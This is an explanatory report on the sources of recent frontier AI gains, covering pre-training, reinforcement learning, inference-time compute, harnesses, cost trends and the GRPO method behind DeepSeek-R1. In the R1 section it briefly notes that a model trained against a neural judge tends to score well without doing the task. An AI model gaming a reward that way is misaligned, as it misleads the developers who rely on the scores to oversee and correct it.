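# What Drives Recent AI Capability Gains: Inference-Time Scaling, Reinforcement Learning, Pre-Training, and the Problem of Undisclosed Training

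## How frontier models are trained and run, and where a gain can enter

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Frontier models are the strongest models at a given time. They have improved quickly since late 2024, most visibly in mathematics, programming and science, and observers usually name two causes. The first is that developers let a model use more compute (calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP) on each answer. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers or actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The older explanation of progress was larger models, more text and more compute in the first stage of training.

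The explanations for a gain differ in who pays for it and how often. A developer pays once for an improvement in training, and every user then has it. If the improvement comes from computing longer on each answer, someone pays again for every question. The explanations also lead to different forecasts, because the data, chips and money needed for each kind of improvement may run short at different times. But a benchmark score is measured at the end of a long process, and a change at almost any step can raise it.

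### From raw text to a base model

A company that wants to sell a model as a programming assistant starts with the data. Its staff collect text and code, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and balance the sources. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At this stage, a developer can improve a model without making it larger by finding more text, choosing it better, or adding synthetic text that other models have generated.

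A false gain can also enter here. If the training data contains a test's questions, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test made up of real software engineering problems. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which models showed up to 35% word-for-word overlap with its problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks.

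Pre-training comes next. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to make the token that actually follows more probable. Pre-training covers trillions of tokens and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Bengio and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute for one frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

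Pre-training produces a base model. Developers can improve it with more compute, by training a larger model, using more text, or both. They can also find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. According to the 2026 report, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. Base models are usually measured by log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, where lower is better. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

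A developer pre-trains a model once, but the size it chooses also affects how much computation every later answer takes, because a larger model of the same design needs more for each token it writes.

Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which continues next-token prediction on selected data such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages (data, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment and later updates) and do not list mid-training separately. So if the programming assistant improves because its developers chose better worked solutions for mid-training, one analyst may credit pre-training and another post-training, without either being wrong.

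### Post-training

A base model continues text but does not yet reliably answer requests, so developers begin post-training, usually with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example requests paired with good replies. The replies may come from people or from another model, and using another model's replies is called distillation. Distillation can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned its model V3 on the outputs of its reasoning model R1 for approximately $10,000, not counting pre-training, and that some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples. But because distillation needs an existing model to copy, it spreads abilities faster than it extends the frontier.

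Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer in full. The programming assistant receives faulty code and writes several candidate repairs, and a program runs the tests. Repairs that pass earn a reward, and training makes their tokens more probable. In an older variant, the reward comes from human preferences, which suits tone and helpfulness better than mathematics. Models trained with RL on checkable problems tend to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. Developers can improve this stage with more problems, harder problems, checkers that are harder to fool, or a longer run.

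The developer also pays for this stage, including the compute used to generate all those attempts, which no customer reads. The 2026 report describes post-training as requiring moderate compute and a great deal of labour, though reasoning models need more resources in both training and use. None of these figures includes unsuccessful experiments, and research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute.

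### Running the finished model

After training, a model's score can still rise without any change to its weights. One reason is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and runs its attempts. A harness for the programming assistant might open the relevant files, run the tests and feed the error message back for another try. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the yearly report by the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich, describes a gain of this kind for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified went from 52.5% to 65.5% when its tools, context and feedback changed but its weights did not. The size of this gain is uncertain, because a sample of 100 tasks leaves an error of around five points on each score. Anyone who compared the two scores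 without knowing about the harness would probably have attributed the gain to a better model.

The other reason is the compute spent on each answer. The model can write a longer chain of thought, make more attempts or call more tools. Raising performance in these ways is commonly called inference-time scaling ("inference" means running a finished model). The customer pays for this compute by the token, or the developer pays for it when the service is free.

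Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can get the same improvement by spending an extra $100 million on training or an extra cent on every answer. The two cost the same after 10 billion answers. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and if each asked ten questions a week, they would reach that total in ten days. For a mass product, training therefore soon becomes cheaper. For a few hundred very hard questions it may never become cheaper, so a laboratory that wants a record score on a small benchmark has good reason to spend at the time of use.

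According to PyTorchKR, the inference cost of reaching the same score has also fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after a year is about a thirteenth of the original. If the trend held, a score that today takes ten times the normal spending per answer would be available at the normal price in about eleven months. Part of that fall must come from better training, so the two routes are less separate than they appear in the invented numbers.

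### Counting attempts: pass@1 and pass@k

The simplest kind of inference-time scaling is making more attempts at each problem. Pass@k measures the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is the share solved in a single try.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 2% of the time. The chance that it fails on all of 100 independent tries is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so it has about an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once. In general, a model that succeeds on one try with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once in k independent tries. This model needs 35 tries for an even chance of success and 228 for a 99% chance.

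Two models with the same pass@1 across a whole benchmark can differ in pass@k. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, while another always solves two of them and never solves the rest. Both score 2% on pass@1, but on pass@100 the first scores about 87% and the second still scores 2%.

A high pass@k also doesn't guarantee a useful product. The measure counts a success if any of the k answers is correct, but the user still has to find that answer. Software tests or a proof checker can identify it for some tasks. Without such a check, a user who samples the 2% model 100 times gets on average two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and the most common answer may well be wrong.

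The same arithmetic applies inside reinforcement learning, because a model can only learn from a reward it sometimes earns. If training allows eight attempts at each problem, a model with a 2% success rate earns at least one reward on about 15% of such problems, compared with about 83% at a 20% success rate. An improvement in pre-training can therefore make the same RL run more productive, which is one reason to be wary of adding up the gains from each stage as though they were independent.

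### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of performance against compute nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: 1, 10, 100, 1,000. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, have this form both for compute in training and for compute at the time of use. A straight line on such a chart means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so that every tenfold increase in compute adds b points. To gain a further d points one has to multiply compute by 10^(d/b), whatever the starting level.

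Let b be 10 points, and let a model score 40% at one cent per answer. It then scores 50% at ten cents, 60% at one dollar and 70% at ten dollars. The three equal gains cost an extra 9 cents, 90 cents and 9 dollars. An enthusiast can look at this line and say that returns show no sign of slowing, and a sceptic can say that they diminish brutally. Both are describing it correctly. (The line has to bend eventually in any case, since no score goes above 100%.)

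Progress can still be steady over time if compute grows exponentially. If the same slope held for training, the fivefold yearly growth in compute would add about seven points every year, and each year's gain would take five times as much compute as the previous year's.

Two lines with the same slope can also represent very different sums of money. A tenfold increase turns one cent into ten cents, but it turns a $500 million training run into a $5 billion one. Spending that starts from a low base can increase tenfold several times before anyone finds it expensive, and its gains during that period will look quick. The slope alone does not show whether those gains will continue at the same pace.

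### What the official assessments claim

The first Key Update, from October 2025, gives official support to the claim that progress now comes mainly from the later stages, but its introduction makes the claim more strongly than its chapter on capabilities. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues write that new training techniques and inference-time enhancements have "primarily driven these advances, rather than simply training larger models". The capabilities chapter attributes recent improvements "in significant part" to post-training and to more computing power during deployment. It also says that pre-training "still remains important" and that the four largest models yet, by size of training run, all date from 2025.

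*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, written by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl for a wider readership, makes an even stronger claim, that the improvements came "largely without the need for larger training runs". These improvements included a rise over 2025 from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It may be true both that developers made their largest training runs that year and that the gains did not need them, but the second claim is about what would have happened without those runs. Testing it would require giving a smaller base model the same post-training and the same compute per answer, then comparing the results. Neither the article nor the Key Update includes such a comparison.

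The full report of February 2026 covers evidence published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that improvements have "increasingly" come from post-training techniques and extra compute at the time of use, "rather than from increasing model size alone". They add that more compute in initial training still improves capabilities.

"Primarily" describes a share, and "increasingly" describes a trend. If the later stages' share of the gains rose from 10% one year to 30% the next, only "increasingly" would be accurate. If it fell from 80% to 60%, only "primarily" would be. Neither document gives a percentage or a way to calculate one, so the change to the 2026 wording, which claims less and is easier to defend, may reflect more careful drafting as much as any change in the evidence.

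Both formulations also contrast the new methods with larger models, which leaves out the better data and algorithms that can improve a base model without enlarging it. In the 2026 report's own example, OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. This is evidence against size as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from data, algorithms, RL or longer chains of thought.

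No later Key Update seems to have revised the wording. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a page last updated on 1 June 2026, lists two updates to the 2025 report, and the second, from November 2025, dealt with risk management. The next official statement came in July 2026 from a different body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established and which Bengio, who also leads the Safety Report, co-chairs. The panel described progress as "driven by new training techniques and inference-time compute scaling", without saying "primarily" or drawing a contrast with larger models. Its executive summary credits investment in computing power, new methods and specialised training data, which together could cover every stage from data collection onwards. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises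 questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel's September 2026 report concerned agents and loss of control. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The Safety Report's own latest wording remains "increasingly", which rests on evidence from 2025 and earlier.

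## The view that most recent gains come from computing more at the time of use

The official assessments give no figure for the share of recent gains that comes from computing more on each answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calculated one in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). For an early reasoning model, he attributed between 63% and 92% of the improvement to longer answers, depending on the benchmark. If this is typical, much of the recent progress requires spending more each time a model is used.

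### Ways of spending more on an answer

A longer chain of thought lets a model split a problem into steps and go back to correct mistakes. Developers usually offer a setting that controls the length, either a level of effort (low, medium or high) or a maximum number of tokens.

A model can also make several attempts in parallel, leaving the harness to choose among them. Without a checker, the harness can return the most common answer. This kind of voting improves accuracy quickly at first, then stops helping. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the right answer is almost certain to win a vote over a hundred attempts. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. With a checker, extra attempts keep helping for longer.

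A model with tools can use the extra tokens to get information that it couldn't have found by thinking alone. Runs with tools can last for millions of tokens, more than fits in a model's context window, so some harnesses replace the older part of the transcript with a summary that the model writes.

The best method depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also compared one long run with several short ones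 using the same total number of tokens. Short parallel runs did best on plain questions and worst on tasks such as working in a computer terminal, probably because each new run has to repeat the early work.

The gains from these methods do not simply add up. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write formal specifications for programs, reports that repeated attempts, explicit reasoning and a guided workflow each raised scores. The workflow was the most efficient of the three when tokens were scarce, but strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained little from adding it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that gains from extra inference depend on the task and on the method of searching and checking.

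### Why returns diminish

Repeated attempts are the easiest case to work through. A hypothetical benchmark has 100 problems in five groups of 20. The model solves problems in the easiest group on one try in 10, in the next group on one try in 100, and so on down to one in 100,000 in the hardest. With one attempt at each problem, it solves about 2 of the 100. That rises to about 15 with ten attempts, 35 with a hundred, 55 with a thousand, 75 with ten thousand and 93 with a hundred thousand.

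In the middle of this range, every tenfold increase in tries adds about 20 points. The model solves the easy problems first, and each remaining group takes ten times as many tries as the one before. On a logarithmic axis, the result is an S-curve with a long straight stretch in the middle.

Real models behave in much the same way. Ord's earlier essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, discusses an experiment called *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best solution. The curves were typically close to straight between about 20% and 80%, and OpenAI's chart for o1 was similar. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this kind of brute force, because otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but he notes that readers can't check this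 from the chart because its compute axis has no numbers.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) makes the same comparison for agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools. It covers budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and measures the quality of solutions in Elo, the chess rating system, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all equally good on average, the first side will have the best attempt ten times out of eleven, which is odds of ten to one. The agents improved over the whole range, and for a while they gained faster than independent attempts would have. Then their gains slowed, and past a certain point a user would do better to divide the budget among several shorter sessions.

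Because of diminishing returns, two models' scores are weak evidence of which is better unless both had the same compute budget. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, against 32% for o1. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for that benchmark. Because OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the increase came from a better model.

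### Ord's division of the gain

A reasoning model may outperform the model it was trained from because it is a better model or because it writes longer answers. Separating these effects requires comparing the two models at the same number of tokens. Ord chose Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that it had been trained from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He calls the older model the base model, although Anthropic had already post-trained it and sold it as a finished product. The research organisation Epoch AI had run both models on the same benchmarks and recorded how many tokens each produced.

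Ord plotted score against output tokens on a logarithmic axis. The points for 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI had run with several thinking budgets, lie close to a straight line. He used this line to estimate what 3.7 Sonnet would score with the number of tokens the older model had used. He calls the difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score the RL boost, an improvement that uses no more output tokens. He attributes the rest of the gain, from the estimate to 3.7 Sonnet's best score, to inference-time scaling.

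| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Inference boost (points) | Total (points) | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the new model could use chains up to 30 times as long as the older model's answers, at 30 times the cost. The 28-point gain is therefore about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Because the line has to bend near 0% and 100%, which matters most for the lopsided AIME result, Ord also tried S-shaped curves. He reports that the RL boost stayed substantially smaller with every curve he fitted.

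The assumption about the starting model is hard to check from outside. If Anthropic started from something better than the October model, then part of the apparent RL boost came from that improvement, and the true RL boost is even smaller. Ord takes this as support for his view. But a better starting model might also have used long chains better, and his method attributes all gains along the line to inference.

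The word "from" in Ord's title raises a deeper problem, because the older model probably could not have gained those 28 points just by writing 30 times as much. Ord says that RL taught the model to use such long chains productively, so counting the contributions in a different order would credit RL with more of the gain. His calculation does show that customers get the gain mostly by paying more for each answer. He expects this to continue, because he estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

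The title is also broader than Ord's conclusion, since it refers to recent AI gains in general, while his conclusion is about the gains from using RL to train reasoning models. His calculation leaves out improvements in pre-training, except any accidentally counted in the RL boost.

### Why Epoch AI arrived at half and half

Two months earlier, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same pair of models and made the same assumption about how the models were related. They found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

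They measure improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. To estimate it, they fit a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, find the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, and divide that by the compute used for the older model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the central estimate is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

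They then repeat the calculation for 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. On a logarithmic chart, this gain is about half as tall as the full tenfold gain. Half the height corresponds to a factor of the square root of ten, so training multiplies the equivalent compute by about three, and extended thinking multiplies it by about three again.

Most of the disagreement with Ord seems to be about which gains to count as training and which as inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, because it reasons within its visible answer. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty but count the benefit as a training gain, while Ord counts it as an inference gain. On MATH level 5, where a tenfold increase in tokens adds 19 points, doubling or tripling the tokens adds six to nine points. Counting these points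 as training gains raises training's share of the 34-point gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the units. On an S-shaped curve, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 50% to 60%, though both gains are ten points. Splits measured in points and in equivalent compute can therefore differ even when both are correct.

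Ord's boundary is better for questions about running costs, because customers pay for every output token, whether or not the product labels it as thinking. But there is little reason to rely on the exact percentages. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain because they had few models to fit, some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, and nobody outside Anthropic could confirm how the two Sonnets were related. Ord's split uses the same small dataset.

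It also uses three tests of mathematics and science, where long reasoning helps most. When Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models across all of Epoch AI's benchmarks, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. For tasks like these, there may be hardly any gain to divide among possible causes.

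### What an agent costs per hour

Ord considers money instead of tokens in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). He starts with the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Horizons have grown exponentially for years. But METR wants to measure the best a model can do, so it lets each model run until its results stop improving, without trying to save money. Part of the growth in horizons may therefore come from increased spending.

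Ord divides the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the length of that horizon to get the price of replacing one hour of human work. He estimated this price from a chart of horizon against spending that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. On that chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour, and a task eight times as long costs about eight times as much. An agent's hourly cost falls at first as spending increases, then rises because each extra dollar eventually buys less additional horizon. Ord calls the cheapest point the sweet spot.

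At their sweet spots, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. Beyond that point, the rates climbed steeply. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its results levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. A task of that length would cost $525 with o3, which fails half the time, compared with $180 for an engineer.

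Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use to lag increasingly behind the published horizons.

The evidence is too limited to support that forecast. It comes from one chart with a handful of models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. He also suspects that the costs shown for the OpenAI models are several times too high, because METR estimated their prices from those of o1. Those models have the highest hourly costs on the chart, so correcting the costs could remove much of the pattern.

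### Larger tasks or worse value

Higher spending on inference doesn't necessarily mean a model is less cost-effective, since larger tasks also cost more when people do them. Ryan Greenblatt makes this objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the cost of running the model rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

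If an agent does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $40, both cost $5 per hour of human work, or about 4% of the engineer's rate. Developers could repeat a gain of this kind many times. If the successor instead needs $400 for the eight-hour task, it costs $50 an hour, or 42% of the engineer's rate, and another step of the same size would make the next agent far more expensive than the engineer.

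Greenblatt expects each model to have a range in which cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, as it does for people, and a point beyond which extra spending achieves little. Better models extend the proportional range. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost. He illustrates the argument with curves based on data he says are fake, so the curves are not evidence for his view of 2025.

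Ord's hourly rate is already a cost relative to human work, so he and Greenblatt largely agree on what to measure. On Ord's chart, o3 fits his own account because its best hourly rate is 100 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok 4 fits Greenblatt's because it is much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but has the same best hourly rate. Deciding between them would require comparing how fast horizons and costs have grown across many models, using reliable prices. Ord is right about the trend if costs double faster than horizons, and otherwise Greenblatt is.

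### How fast the same performance gets cheaper

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that RL unlocks new tasks largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, and that users have to pay for those outputs each time. Its main reply is that even if new abilities are expensive at first, the high price may not last.

For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini on its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on its low setting needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the newer model costs more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. At that pace, the cost would fall by a factor of about five over a full year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's rough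 overall estimate of 5 to 10.

Several changes contribute to the fall. Developers can distil large models into small ones and train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and newer chips make each token cheaper. Epoch AI adds that models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents, and that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks miss. The measured fall may therefore overstate what users get.

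In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report similar numbers from a larger dataset, which combines historical token prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but with only 13 data points it was so uncertain that the cost might not have fallen at all. When they restricted the data to models that anyone can download and run, which are sold at thin profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper chips, the cost still fell by a factor of about three a year. They attribute this remaining decline to better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data.

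Other estimates are far higher. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token at a given performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the cost of running a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 after he weighted the estimates by their precision and left out one extreme threshold. Prices per token don't account for newer models writing more tokens, and the earlier study also included the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that raw price declines also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training compute that developers use to make models cheaper to run. For the cost of completing a fixed benchmark,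 a factor of 5 to 10 a year seems the most defensible figure. PyTorchKR's reported fall of 47% a quarter, a factor of about 13 a year, is not far above that range.

At that pace, o3's price of $350 an hour would have fallen to the engineer's $120 within about six to eight months. Ord is probably right that practical use lags behind the best published results, but the lag here is short. It would grow only if new models kept launching at ever higher multiples of the human price.

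That remains possible, because the price of the best available performance has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They give an example of how this can happen while inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold, but a further improvement of 1% needs a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the new record rises tenfold. Buyers can then get last year's performance for much less, even though the best performance costs more each year.

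### Newer models at equal budgets

Ord's split applies to one pair of models, the later released in February 2025. He considers changes between generations of reasoning models more important to study next. If newer models did better only because they used more tokens, they would score the same as older models given equal token budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues tested something close to this view using prices. They measured how fast benchmark scores improved over time, first ignoring cost and then holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. On GPQA Diamond, fixing the cost reduced the rate of improvement by about half, so around half of the progress accompanied higher spending. The reduction was only about 15% on mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures come from models that gave good value for their price. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding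 cost fixed made no difference, although seven models are too few to prove much.

The AIME result seems to conflict with Ord's, since he attributed 92% of the gain on that test to inference. Both can be true, because a long chain of thought from a cheap model may cost no more than a short answer from an expensive one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and SWE-bench Verified benefited especially from RL, which doesn't directly raise the price of an answer. Their measure also counts the higher price of larger models as spending, so even the half on GPQA Diamond doesn't reflect longer answers alone.

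The best measurements at equal numbers of tokens come from McFadyen and colleagues. Their main experiment covered three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave every model the same harness and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and ran each task five times with feedback and five times without. For two sets of hacking tasks, they used earlier runs by ten models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

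Extra tokens still helped these models on some tests. Going from the usual budget of 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, although the test used only 12 problems and results differed widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points, or about 6 for each tenfold increase. All ten models were still improving on the shorter hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On a test of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added just as little. The scoring method favors larger budgets because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later abandons that answer.

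On all six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations, newer models could solve more of the tasks within the same token limits, so longer answers alone do not explain the differences between generations. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on five of the six benchmarks, and with fewer tokens on four. Their advantage was often clearest at large token budgets, so better training and more inference seem to reinforce each other.

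Ruiloba Portilla found a similar pattern over a longer period. He grouped models by the half-year of their release and plotted the average score of the top ten at each level of token use. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens. They could also use more tokens before their scores stopped rising, but the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend. Training mattered at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed about 111,000. (He describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures give about 1.2, a factor of 14.) He simply compared released models, which differ in many ways besides training compute.

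A newer model may cost more per token, as GPT-5.2 did, so using the same number of tokens can still cost more. Even so, these results make it hard to apply Ord's percentages to the progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His claim better describes how the first reasoning models improved on their predecessors and why record results tend to be expensive when they first appear.

The upward shift at equal budgets must come from changes to the models themselves, which could be more RL, better pre-training, better data or all three. Ord anticipated this problem when he wrote that gains from other sources would inflate the apparent effect of RL in comparisons between publicly released models, and that outsiders lack the data to correct for them.

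## The view that reinforcement learning is the main new source of capability

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the obvious explanation for the gains at equal token budgets, because developers began using it on a large scale for reasoning at about the time the gains appeared. The public evidence comes mostly from one detailed recipe, in which a modest amount of RL greatly raised a model's mathematics scores, and from curves that show scores rising with more RL compute. Researchers disagree about how far that trend will continue.

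### How a model learns from a right-or-wrong verdict

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the RL term for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) The model writes a group of answers to the same question. A program checks each one and gives a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. This quantity is the answer's advantage:

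advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

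| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly. But if all 8 answers fail, or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. So RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds and questions on which the model sometimes fails.

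Larger groups help with hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, sampling 16 answers instead of 8 raises the chance of at least one reward from 15% to 28%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than older methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

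An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. This is hard to predict when the model may switch to a different answer several thousand tokens later. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

Two further terms keep the training stable. One takes the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the model wrote the answer, and stops rewarding increases once that ratio passes a limit. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

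This procedure gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, including tokens in mistakes that the model later corrected. Because it doesn't identify which steps were good, training has to average over many answers before useful steps stand out. This is one reason RL uses so much compute relative to how much the model learns.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 was the first widely studied reasoning model with a published training method. DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* later published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025).

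R1-Zero, a companion model, is the more informative experiment. DeepSeek took V3's base model, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied GRPO without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek instructed the model only to reason first and then answer, inside set markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to using the markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge, because a model in a long training run tends to find ways to score well with such a judge without doing the task.

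Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the final score to 86.7%.

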